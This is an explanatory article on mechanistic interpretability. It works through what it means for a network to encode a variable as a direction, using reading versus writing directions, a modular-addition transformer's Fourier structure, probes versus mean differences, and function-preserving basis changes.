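# Directions and Bases in Activation Space: When a Network Can Be Said to Encode a Variable

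## What it means to say that a network stores cos(wx) as a direction

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained neural network to learn how it arrives at its outputs. They often report that a network represents some quantity, such as the sentiment of a film review, the latitude of a place or the state of a board game, as a direction. The general idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

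We can examine what such a finding means in a very small network, a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that adds two numbers x and y modulo 113. This means it returns the remainder when x + y is divided by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress measures for grokking* that the network converts the addition into rotation about a circle. A position on a circle has a cosine and a sine, so the network needs cos(wx) and sin(wx). Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so the wave returns to its starting value after 113 steps. Saying that the network stores cos(wx) as a direction is a claim about vectors, and making it precise takes little more than school mathematics.

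### Activations as vectors

A neural network computes in layers, each made up of units. For a given input, every unit takes a numerical value, called its activation. The activations of one layer, written as a list, form a vector. With two units, the vector (2, 1) is an arrow that goes two steps right and one step up. With 128 units, the arrow can't be drawn, but the same rules for adding and stretching vectors apply. Activation space is the vector space whose points are the possible values of one hidden layer, with one coordinate per unit. The native coordinates are the axes in which the computer stores these values, one per unit. A direction is a vector with its length ignored, so (2, 1) and (4, 2) give the same direction.

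The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For example, (2, 1)·(1, −1) = 2 − 1 = 1. The projection of a vector a onto a direction d is the multiple of d closest to a. It equals d multiplied by (a·d)/(d·d).

A basis is a set of vectors that can be scaled and added to produce every vector in the space in exactly one way. The scaling factors are the vector's coordinates. Changing the basis changes the coordinates used to describe each point without moving the point.

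In a transformer, the residual stream is a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. It starts as the embedding, a learned list of numbers for each input symbol. Each layer's version equals the previous version plus the outputs of that layer's components (online notes *mechanistic interpretability part 4*, 2025). A component can therefore pass on a number by adding a multiple of some fixed vector to the stream, and a later component can read it with a dot product.

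### The claim and a worked example

Neel Nanda, who led the work of taking the modular-addition network apart, put the claim in 2022 roughly as follows. The network has to keep several variables in one vector of activations. It gives each of them a direction of its own, and anyone who projects the vector onto that direction gets a coefficient, which is the variable. As a formula, for the activation a(x) on input x:

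a(x) = cos(wx)·u + sin(wx)·v + the rest

with u and v two fixed vectors. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the general hypothesis in the same way, as a hidden state that is the sum of one vector per concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, multiply each vector by the current value of its feature (their word for a property of the input) before adding. They also clear up a likely misunderstanding. The cosine is anything but a linear function of x, and it does not need to be one. Only the step from the variable to the activation has to be linear.

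An example with numbers modulo 4 and a layer of two units is small enough to check by hand. Here w = 2π/4, so each step in x is a quarter turn, and the activations follow the formula with u = (2, 1), v = (1, 1) and no remainder.

| x | unit 1 | unit 2 | cos(wx) | sin(wx) | even (1) or odd (−1) | coefficient on projecting onto (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
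| 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.6 |

The cosine's writing direction is (2, 1), the vector by which the activation moves when the cosine increases by one and the sine stays fixed. Projecting the activation onto this vector does not return the cosine. For x = 1 the cosine is 0, but the projection gives 0.6, because the sine's writing direction, (1, 1), is not at right angles to (2, 1) and the sine therefore contributes to the projection. The cosine's reading direction, the vector whose dot product with the activation returns the cosine, is (1, −1). This dot product is unit 1 minus unit 2, and for the four activations it gives 1, 0, −1, 0. A variable's reading and writing directions coincide, apart from length, when its writing direction is at right angles to those of all the other variables. In that case Nanda's wording is exact. Otherwise "projecting onto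 the direction" is shorthand that leaves unclear which of the two directions is meant.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that features are represented linearly and that later parts of the network can access them linearly. The second does not follow from the first. If the two-unit layer above also stored a third, independent variable along a third direction, no reading direction could recover the cosine cleanly, because it would have to be at right angles to both of the other variables' directions, which is impossible in a plane. Elhage and colleagues call storing more features than there are dimensions superposition. It causes interference between features, which a network can tolerate if few of them are active at a time. Under the assumptions of *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the number of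 features a layer can store while keeping them linearly accessible grows exponentially with its number of units. So a reading direction in a large model will often recover its variable only approximately.

### Two different choices of basis

The word "basis" turns up in two places in this kind of work, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The column for unit 1 lists one number for each input, 2, 1, −2 and −1, so it is a function of x. The functions on four inputs form a four-dimensional vector space, and this space has bases too. The simplest consists of one-hot indicators, each of which is 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. In this basis, unit 1 is twice the indicator of 0, plus the indicator of 1, minus twice the indicator of 2, minus the indicator of 3. The Fourier basis consists of the constant function and the sine and cosine waves that together can express any function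 of a number modulo p. For p = 4, these are the constant, cos(wx), sin(wx) and the wave that alternates between 1 and −1. For p = 113, they are the constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines. In the Fourier basis, unit 1 is 2cos(wx) + sin(wx) and unit 2 is cos(wx) + sin(wx).

Indicators, such as "the input is 2", and waves, such as "the cosine of the input's angle", are two choices of variables for describing the same activations. The description with waves is shorter. Indicators require four vectors, which are the four rows of the table. Waves require only two, (2, 1) for the cosine and (1, 1) for the sine, because the constant and the alternating wave have zero vectors. Similarly, in the modular-addition network, all but a few frequencies have vectors close to zero.

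The other choice is which axes to use for activation space. We can replace unit 1 and unit 2 with two new coordinates, c = unit 1 − unit 2 and s = 2·unit 2 − unit 1. The four activations then become (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the first coordinate is the cosine, which neither unit gave on its own. The next layer's weights must change to match. If one of its units computed 3·unit 1 + unit 2, it must now compute 7c + 4s, which gives the same number for every input. Elhage and colleagues describe the same change for word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and its inverse to the following weights produces an identical model. This function-preserving change of basis is not possible everywhere in a network, because an activation function that acts on each unit separately ties the computation to the original coordinates.

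In matrix terms, the activations form a table with four rows and two columns. Switching from indicators to waves mixes the rows, switching axes mixes the columns, and one can do either without the other. "The network works in the Fourier basis" is a claim about rows. It means that, of all functions of x, a few waves have sizeable vectors attached. This can be true however those vectors lie relative to the units. Choosing new axes cannot make the layer store the alternating wave, because that wave's vector is zero and stays zero in any coordinates.

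### Four claims of different strength

Someone who reports that a network stores cos(wx) as a direction may have any of the following in mind.

1. One can decode the variable: some function, however complicated, returns cos(wx) from the activation.
2. The variable has a linear reading direction: a dot product, perhaps plus a constant, returns it.
3. The variable lies along a native coordinate: a single unit's activation gives it, up to scale and a constant.
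4. The network uses the variable: later computation depends on what the activation holds in that direction.

Being decodable is a weak requirement. All four activations in the table differ, so a lookup list can recover x, and with it every function of x. One such function is the parity of x, written as 1 for even and −1 for odd, which the expression 2·unit 1·unit 2 − 3·unit 2² computes exactly. Yet parity has no reading direction. The activations for 0 and 2 are opposite vectors, so their dot products with any direction cancel, and the average reading over these two inputs equals whatever constant one adds. That constant would have to be 1, since both inputs are even. But the activations for 1 and 3 are also opposite, and the same argument requires the constant to be −1.

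Researchers who use probes (small models fitted to predict a variable from activations) have long distinguished between whether information is present and whether it can be decoded linearly. Lee and colleagues cite 2021 work by White and others, in which a non-linear probe recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. The information may therefore still be present when a linear probe fails. Linear access still matters because a unit typically computes a weighted sum of the previous layer first, so, as Elhage and colleagues argue, it can select a linearly represented feature in one step, whereas a non-linearly represented feature takes more steps.

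The cosine in the table has a reading direction, but no unit carries it alone. Unit 1 carries 2cos(wx) + sin(wx), which is a different variable. Elhage and colleagues use a stricter standard and call a representation basis-aligned only if every feature's writing direction lies along a single unit's axis. Theory gives no reason to expect such alignment in the residual stream, although Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that the individual coordinates of real transformers do stand out.

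An observer could read the cosine off this layer without error even if the network never used it. Suppose that the next layer computes only the sine, 2·unit 2 − unit 1. Adding (2, 1) to the activation then raises the cosine by one but changes nothing downstream, since 2·1 − 2 = 0. A variable that lies along a native coordinate also has a linear reading direction, and any variable with such a direction can be decoded. Whether the network uses the variable is a separate question, because a variable with its own unit may have no effect on the output, while one spread over all the units may determine it. Lee and colleagues likewise distinguish the formation of a representation, for which a linear probe gives evidence, from its use, which has to be tested by intervening on the activations and watching the output. They find that the literature often conflates the two. Nanda, Chan and colleagues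 provided both kinds of evidence for the modular-addition network by analysing its activations and weights and by performing ablations, in which they removed wave components to see what the network lost.

### What a complete claim has to name

The popular form of the hypothesis is that networks represent features of the input as directions. Lee and colleagues follow Lewis Smith (2024) in distinguishing a strong reading, on which this is true of all features, from a weak one, on which it is true of some. The strong reading has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent on a circle. The weak reading is too vague to test, because its defender can always reply that the feature in question is not among the "some", and Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis.

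They address this by making the claim about one case at a time. They fix a model, a location in it, a variable, a distribution of inputs, a measure of error and a tolerance. The variable is linearly represented at that location if, for some matrix W and constant b, W·a + b estimates the variable from the activation a with an average error within the tolerance. The model uses this representation if a specified intervention on the activation changes the output as a corresponding change in the variable would.

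A network trained on records of the board game Othello shows why one must name the variable. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, which could have looked like evidence of a non-linear representation. When the probes instead had to tell the stones of the player about to move from those of the opponent, accuracy rose to 99% in the fourth layer. The two variables carry the same information to anyone who knows whose turn it is, but the sign relating them flips whenever the turn changes, so a direction that reads one cannot read the other. Similarly, no single direction puts the days of the week in order when they lie on a circle, but the cosine and sine of a day's angle would each have a reading direction in the circle's plane. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes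 the features to be.

The layer matters because results from one layer do not carry over to others. Lee and colleagues cite a study of hallucination, refusal, sycophancy and other traits in a 28-layer model, where linear probes and interventions worked best at layer 15. The best-known theoretical derivations of linear structure apply only to the last layer, just before the model turns its activations into a prediction, so they do not establish claims about directions in the middle of a network. Why the middle layers do better in practice is still an open question.

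The most telling evidence about the choice of data comes from images. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, examined 46 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector. They used several types of image that can show a number, including handwritten digits, raised fingers and rendered spheres. Within each type, they matched images of two with similar images of three, computed the differences between the vectors, and checked whether each difference pointed the same way as the average of the others. It did so more than chance would allow in every encoder and every type. But a direction from one type of image fitted the differences in another type in only 46.9% of cases, and even then the fit was modest. The study gives full results for a CLIP encoder, which was trained on images with captions. All twelve transfers between types were statistically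 significant in that encoder, but the cosine of the angle between direction and difference (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) averaged between 0.08 and 0.29 for each transfer, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a type. Testing handwritten digits alone would have revealed a direction for "one more", but not how poorly it fits other types of image.

A claim that a network stores cos(wx) as a direction has to refer to a particular trained network, not just an architecture. Retraining the modular-addition transformer from a different random initialization generally produces different frequencies, so for a given w, cos(wx) may have a sizeable vector in one trained copy and a near-zero vector in another.

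A complete claim for that network might be that, in this trained copy, a linear function of the residual stream directly after the embedding of x returns cos(2πkx/113) for a stated k, over all 113 possible inputs, with an average squared error below a stated bound. Choosing the data is easy here because every input can be tested, which no one can do for a language model. The definition doesn't specify the error bound, so the researcher has to choose it. An accuracy of 75% on the Othello stones passes or fails depending on the tolerance, so any report of a result should include the measured accuracy or error.

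## Finding the directions and reading the variable off them

To measure how well a direction returns cos(wx), researchers first have to find the direction. Nanda and colleagues found theirs in the weights of the trained modular-addition network, then projected the activations onto them and checked the resulting values. Other researchers have since repeated the procedure on networks with quite different designs.

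### The network and its training

The input is three symbols: x, y and an equals sign. At the equals sign, the network produces a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers and predicts the answer with the highest logit. The residual stream has 128 coordinates. Four attention heads copy information from the positions of x and y to the position of the equals sign. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows, with 512 units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Finally, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits. Nanda and colleagues left out LayerNorm, a rescaling step that most transformers include, so the path from the neurons to the logits is linear.

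There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network was trained on 30% of them and tested on the rest. Training took 40,000 passes through the data with the AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at every step, so a weight stays large only if that helps lower the loss, the measure of error that training minimises.

The network had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 passes, but it began to get the test pairs right only after about 10,000. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and Nanda and colleagues began the study to explain it. They worked out the algorithm in the finished network, then looked for traces of it at earlier stages of training. The algorithm had been growing steadily since about pass 1,400. The jump came when weight decay removed the memorised answers, between passes 9,400 and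 14,000.

### Adding by rotating

The algorithm uses a handful of key frequencies k, each with its own wₖ = 2πk/113. It has four steps.

1. The embedding turns x into cos(wₖx) and sin(wₖx), and y into cos(wₖy) and sin(wₖy).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:
   cos(wₖ(x + y)) = cos(wₖx)cos(wₖy) − sin(wₖx)sin(wₖy)
   sin(wₖ(x + y)) = sin(wₖx)cos(wₖy) + cos(wₖx)sin(wₖy)
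3. For each possible answer z, the output weights compute
   cos(wₖ(x + y − z)) = cos(wₖ(x + y))cos(wₖz) + sin(wₖ(x + y))sin(wₖz)
4. The logit for z is a weighted sum of these cosines over the key frequencies.

Step 2 requires multiplying one variable by another. Step 3 only requires multiplying variables by constants, because cos(wₖz) and sin(wₖz) are fixed numbers for each candidate answer z, so the weights can store them. The cosine in step 3 equals 1 if z is the correct answer and is smaller for every other z.

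With only one frequency, the correct answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong answers. An answer off by 8 gets 0.998 for k = 14, but it gets −0.990 for k = 35, so adding the two waves rules it out. An answer off by 16 gets more than 0.96 from both waves, but a third wave, with k = 52, is negative there. Nanda and colleagues call the algorithm Fourier multiplication. Later papers renamed it Clock, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

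### Taking the directions from the weights

The embedding matrix is a table with one row of 128 numbers for each of the 113 inputs. As with the small table for numbers modulo 4, one can write each row E(x) as a sum of waves, each multiplied by a vector:

E(x) = constant + Σₖ [cos(wₖx)·uₖ + sin(wₖx)·vₖ]

The vectors uₖ and vₖ are the writing directions of the cosines and sines. A Fourier transform along the input axis finds them. For the cosines it is

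uₖ = (2/113)·Σₓ cos(wₖx)·E(x)

This works because the product of two different waves in the Fourier basis sums to zero over all 113 inputs, while the square of a cosine sums to 113/2. Only the uₖ term therefore remains. For the modulo-4 table, the formula gives (2/4)·[(2, 1) − (−2, −1)] = (2, 1), the cosine's writing direction.

Waves can describe any table with 113 rows in this way, so the finding lies in the lengths of the vectors. Of the 56 frequencies, only six have vectors of appreciable length in the embedding, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of those: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. (How much a sparse spectrum proves is a separate matter.)

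Nanda and colleagues then did the same at the output end. The neurons influence the logits through the MLP's output weights followed by the unembedding, and these two matrices multiply into a single neuron-to-logit map with 113 rows and 512 columns. The residual stream also carries some information past the MLP, but removing this bypass leaves the accuracy unchanged and raises the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to at most 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, so they ignored it.

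This time the Fourier transform runs along the 113 possible answers, and only the five key frequencies come out with significant length. If h stands for the 512 neuron activations, the result is

logit(z) ≈ Σₖ [cos(wₖz)·(rₖ·h) + sin(wₖz)·(sₖ·h)]

with ten vectors, rₖ and sₖ for each key frequency. The approximation is very close. What it leaves out of the neuron-to-logit map has less than 0.55% of the map's size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries.

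Almost everything the output weights use from the 512 activations is thus contained in ten dot products. If the network runs the algorithm above, rₖ·h should be a multiple of cos(wₖ(x + y)), and sₖ·h a multiple of the matching sine. The construction doesn't guarantee this, because it computes the vectors from the output weights alone, without using x or y. This was checked by calculating the dot products for the pairs (x, y) and taking a Fourier transform of the results in both inputs.

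| k | cos(wₖx)cos(wₖy) in rₖ·h | sin(wₖx)sin(wₖy) in rₖ·h | variance of rₖ·h explained by cos(wₖ(x + y)) | variance of sₖ·h explained by sin(wₖ(x + y)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6 | −43.6 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 35 | 40.7 | −43.6 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8 | −44.8 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 42 | 64.6 | −68.5 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 52 | 60.5 | −65.5 | 97.4% | 98.2% |

The trigonometric identity requires the two coefficients in each row to have the same size and opposite signs. They do for k = 41, but in the other rows their sizes differ by up to about 8%. The last two columns show how good the reading is. A complete claim about these directions would also have to state the error, which is the 2 to 7% of variance left unexplained.

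The logits fit the formula about as well. There is one logit for each pair of inputs and each possible answer, about 1.4 million (113³) in all. A weighted sum of cos(wₖ(x + y − z)) over the key frequencies, with five fitted weights, explains 95% of their variance. Replacing the network's logits with this sum lowers the loss on the test pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. So at least part of what the formula leaves out makes the network's predictions worse.

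### Where the products come from

The embedding supplies cos(wₖx) and cos(wₖy) separately, so some part of the network has to multiply them. Attention heads are well suited to this because a head multiplies the vector it copies from a position by the share of attention it gives that position. If the share depends on one cosine and the vector on the other, the head's output contains their product.

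In this network, each head's share of attention to x follows the formula

0.5 + α·[cos(wₖx) − cos(wₖy)] + β·[sin(wₖx) − sin(wₖy)]

for a single key frequency, with constants α and β that differ from head to head. The formula explains 98 to 99% of the variance. Two heads, with k = 35 and k = 52, copy vectors that consist mostly of the same frequency, so they produce the required products. The other two both have k = 42, and their shares of attention vary in opposite ways and add up to almost exactly one. They copy all five key frequencies, which amplifies the embedding. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these two heads make up for it.

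Most neurons depend mainly on one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single key frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. Frequency 14 has 44 such neurons, and the weights from them to the logits consist almost entirely of the cosine and sine of that frequency. The reading directions for frequency 14 therefore have most of their weight on these 44 neurons and very little on the neurons of the other four groups. Even so, the network does not have one neuron per variable, since the cosine of the sum is spread over dozens of neurons.

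### What happens when parts are removed

If the description is right, replacing parts of the network with their idealised versions should not hurt its performance, and deleting the key frequencies should ruin it. Nanda and colleagues tested this with a series of ablations.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| replacing the 433 neurons' activations with their polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
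| keeping only the cos(wₖ(x + y)) and sin(wₖ(x + y)) terms of the neurons' polynomials | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| deleting everything but the key frequencies from the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| keeping only the part of h that lies in the span of the ten reading directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| keeping only the part of h at right angles to all ten | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions this network does worse than guessing. When the frequencies were deleted from the logits one at a time, removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm.

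The losses in the table are around 10⁻⁷, where the network assigns almost all the probability to the correct answer, so a change of 50 or 70% affects only its confidence. The last two rows are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the neuron-to-logit map consists almost entirely of the ten reading directions, and anything perpendicular to them could hardly have affected the logits anyway. The third row is better evidence for the cosine and sine of the sum, because the network becomes more confident even when the other terms, including other combinations of the same frequencies, are removed from the neurons' polynomials.

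### The same procedure on other networks

Nanda and colleagues trained four more copies of the network from different random starting weights. Each had three or four key frequencies; one copy had 40, 44 and 53. The cosine or sine of the sum explained between 92.7% and 99.3% of the variance along each reading direction. Deleting the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

Results were weaker for networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. These networks also learned to add, but their embeddings were not sparse in the Fourier basis. At a dropout rate of 0.2, eight or nine frequencies explained only 71 to 74% of the variance in the logits. Picking out the few long vectors in the embedding therefore works only if training has made the embedding sparse in the Fourier basis.

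Architecture seems to matter less. A recurrent network takes in its symbols one at a time and updates a single hidden state after each. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one with 256 units to add modulo 113 and found the same six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) in the embedding, the hidden states and the output weights. He got reading directions from a singular value decomposition of the output matrix, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix responds to each. Twelve of these directions were enough for full accuracy, and they formed six pairs, each with one dominant frequency. Along these directions, the final hidden state matched a combination of cos(wₖ(x + y)) and sin(wₖ(x + y)) with relative errors between 0.3 and 1.7%.

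The decomposition worked less neatly in the embedding, where the leading singular vector mixed frequencies 47 and 29. A singular value decomposition orders directions by strength, regardless of which function of x they carry. It can therefore find the subspace that a layer uses without separating the variables inside it, whereas the Fourier transform separates them by construction.

Rangamani also deleted frequencies from the output layer. Deleting any one of the six left the accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Accuracy was 87.3% with three deleted, 28.3% with four, and 0.885%, the chance level, with all six. This is compatible with the result for the transformer, where losing one key frequency raised the loss considerably, because the probability a network assigns to the correct answer can drop a lot while that answer remains the most probable.

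*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies the readout to a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that receives the two numbers as pictures. This model also combines periodic features of the inputs through the trigonometric identities.

The procedure can mislead, as multiplication modulo p shows. Earlier researchers found appreciable vectors at all frequencies in networks that had learned this task, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the spread comes from using the wrong waves. If p is prime, the powers of a suitable number g run through all numbers from 1 to p − 1, so each of these has an exponent, called its discrete logarithm. For example, modulo 5 with g = 2, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 have the exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying two numbers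 adds their exponents, so 2·4 has exponent 1 + 2 = 3, which is the exponent of 3, the remainder when 8 is divided by 5. The embedding is sparse again when written in waves of the exponent, and the neurons fall into groups by frequency. A dense spectrum in x therefore shows only that waves in x are a poor choice of variables.

### Why projecting onto a writing direction can give the wrong value

The Fourier transform of the embedding gives writing directions, and the Fourier transform of the neuron-to-logit map gives reading directions. Nanda and colleagues took their dot products with reading directions, so their readings are sound. But someone who wanted to read cos(wₖx) off the embedding would have only the writing direction uₖ, and could make the same mistake as with the modulo-4 table.

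An example with round numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose that a layer of two units stores two variables with the writing directions u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. The first variable has the value 2 and the second has the value 1. The activation is

h = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

Projecting h onto u₁ gives 2.6 instead of the first variable's true value of 2. The extra 0.6 is the second variable's value, 1, times u₁·u₂, the overlap of the two writing directions. Projecting h onto u₂ gives 2.6·0.6 + 0.8·0.8 = 2.2, more than twice the second variable's true value of 1. This error is larger because the same overlap is multiplied by the first variable's value, 2.

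The reading direction r₁ for the first variable must satisfy r₁·u₁ = 1, so that the reading rises by one when the variable does, and r₁·u₂ = 0, so that the second variable doesn't affect it. The solution is r₁ = (1, −0.75), which gives a reading of 2.6 − 0.75·0.8 = 2, the correct value. For the second variable, the same reasoning gives r₂ = (0, 1.25) and a reading of 1.25·0.8 = 1.

The first variable doesn't affect unit 2, since the second coordinate of u₁ is zero. Unit 2 still has a weight of −0.75 in the reading direction r₁, because it responds only to the second variable and can therefore be used to subtract that variable's contribution to unit 1. So a nonzero weight in r₁ doesn't mean that the unit stores the first variable.

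Using a reading direction for writing also fails. If an experimenter adds r₁ to the activation to raise the first variable by one, that variable rises by r₁·r₁ = 1.56, and the second falls by 0.94. Adding u₁ raises the first variable by exactly one and does not change the second.

If a layer stores as many variables as it has units, and their writing directions form the columns of an invertible matrix, the reading directions are the rows of its inverse. Each reading direction therefore depends on all the writing directions, and discovering another variable in the layer can change it. When there are fewer variables than units, more than one reading direction works for each variable. The embedding has 128 coordinates and only about a dozen sizeable waves, so adding a vector at right angles to all of the waves' writing directions to a reading direction doesn't change what it returns for those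 waves. Which version reads best depends on what else is in the layer, and has to be determined statistically.

### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers ran into this problem before interpretability researchers did. They record electrical activity at many points on the scalp, or blood flow at many points in the brain, and train linear classifiers to tell what a person is doing or seeing. The measuring points with large weights are not necessarily where the relevant activity occurs. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. They call the classifier's weights a filter, which corresponds to a reading direction. They call the vector that shows how strongly a signal appears at each measuring point a pattern,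 which corresponds to a writing direction.

Their simplest example has two channels. Channel 1 picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and channel 2 picks up only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), which subtracts the heartbeat and weights both channels equally strongly. The pattern is (1, 0), since only channel 1 contains the signal. In another of their examples, channel 2 has the same average under both conditions, so it carries no information about the condition by itself, but the optimal classifier still gives it twice the weight of channel 1. This helps because the noise in the two channels is correlated. The filter's output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone.

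Haufe and colleagues proved that each set of filters has exactly one matching set of patterns, provided that whatever the patterns leave unexplained is uncorrelated with the filters' outputs. For a single reading direction r, the formula is

writing direction = Σ·r / Var(r·h)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how each pair of units varies together. In words, one measures how much each unit changes, on average, when the reading rises by one. In the two-unit example, suppose that the two variables are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Then Σ has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), the variance of the reading is 1, and Σ·(1, −0.75) = (1, 0), which is u₁. If there are as many filters as channels, the formula reduces to inverting the matrix of filters and transposing it, the same relation as in the example. A filter and its pattern point the same way if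 the channels are uncorrelated and vary equally, and real neuroimaging data hardly ever have uncorrelated channels.

Scalp recordings allow a physical check because researchers know how electric fields spread through the head. Haufe and colleagues extracted five resting rhythms from one person's recordings and tried to fit each rhythm's pattern and filter with a single source in the brain. The fits had correlations above 0.96 for the patterns and below 0.56 for the filters. In simulations with 64 channels, the patterns recovered from the filters matched the true ones well and varied much less from one data set to the next than the filters did.

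If the filter's reading contains remnants of other signals, the pattern the formula gives will contain them too. Correlated variables are also a problem. If the second variable in the two-unit example tends to rise by 0.5 whenever the first rises by one, measuring how the units change with the first variable gives u₁ + 0.5·u₂ = (1.3, 0.4), a mixture of both writing directions.

The modular-addition network avoids this difficulty. The Fourier transform of its embedding does the same calculation, dividing each unit's covariance with a cosine by the cosine's variance, which is 1/2 over the 113 inputs. The waves are exactly uncorrelated over the full set of inputs, so each vector the transform returns belongs to one wave. In a language model, many properties of a text are correlated, and no one can run the model on every possible text to balance them out.

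### Probe weights or a difference of means

For language models, researchers usually start with a set of texts that have some property and a set that lack it. They then commonly either train a linear probe on the model's activations and take its weights, or subtract the average activation of one set from that of the other. The probe's weights are a filter, while the difference of means is a pattern, because the covariance formula reduces to exactly this difference when the variable has only two values.

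Linear discriminant analysis, one type of probe, makes the relation explicit. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the two sets, which turns the vector away from directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. The formula of Haufe and colleagues turns the result back into the difference of means. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that this completely removes the influence of suppressor variables, which carry no information about the property but help the classifier cancel noise, as the heartbeat channel does. How far the probe turns depends on the noise. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) states that the unrelated signals largely determine the direction of a linear model's weights.

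To test which vector is closer to the true direction, we need cases where that direction is known. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) created such cases in *Navigating Neural Space* by adding features to images. They stamped text onto photographs of skin cancer, brightened some X-rays of hands and swapped the body parts of computer-generated birds. Each image with the feature had a twin without it, and they used the difference between the twins' activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 image network, and for all three kinds of image, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the weights of a linear classifier were. The classifier was better at telling images with the feature from images without it, which is what it is trained to do.

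Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar split in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They looked at truthfulness and at the sentiment of reviews, and computed a range of directions from

(Σ + λI)⁻¹·(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the property, Σ is now the covariance within the two sets and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a vector close to a probe, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. They used each direction to detect the property and also to steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations and observing the change in behaviour. A stronger push has more effect in any direction, so they compared all directions at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

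In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the best direction for steering was either the difference of means or closer to it than the best direction for detection was. For sentiment, however, a direction partway from the difference of means to the probe had a 27 to 56% stronger effect than the difference of means itself, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for detection and steering matched. The activations have thousands of coordinates, more than there were examples to estimate Σ from, so Σ has no inverse and a positive λ is needed. The results apply only to this family of directions. With so few examples, a probe trained by logistic regression, a common choice in practice, can point in yet another direction.

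## Which changes of basis leave the network's function the same

To compare two steering vectors, or a steering vector with a probe, researchers usually compute the cosine of the angle between them. In many parts of a network, a change of basis can alter this angle without changing the network's function, so the angle depends on the particular weights and not only on the function they compute. How serious this problem is depends on where in the network the angle is measured.

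### How directions change with the axes

Suppose that one layer computes h = Vz + b from its input z, and the next computes Wh. Pick any invertible matrix A, and replace V with AV, b with Ab and W with WA⁻¹. The activation is now Ah, and the next layer computes

WA⁻¹·Ah = Wh

which is what it computed before. All later numbers, including the outputs, stay the same.

If raising a variable by one added u to the old activation, it adds Au to the new one, so the writing direction u becomes Au. The new reading direction r′ must give the same value as before, so r′·Ah must equal r·h for every h, which requires r′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀr. The matrix (A⁻¹)ᵀ, called the inverse transpose of A, is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped.

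The two-unit layer from the previous section stored the values 2 and 1 along u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Let A = diag(1, 2), the matrix that leaves unit 1 unchanged and doubles unit 2.

| | before | after |
|---|---|---|
| activation h | (2.6, 0.8) | (2.6, 1.6) |
| writing directions u₁ and u₂ | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) and (0.6, 1.6) |
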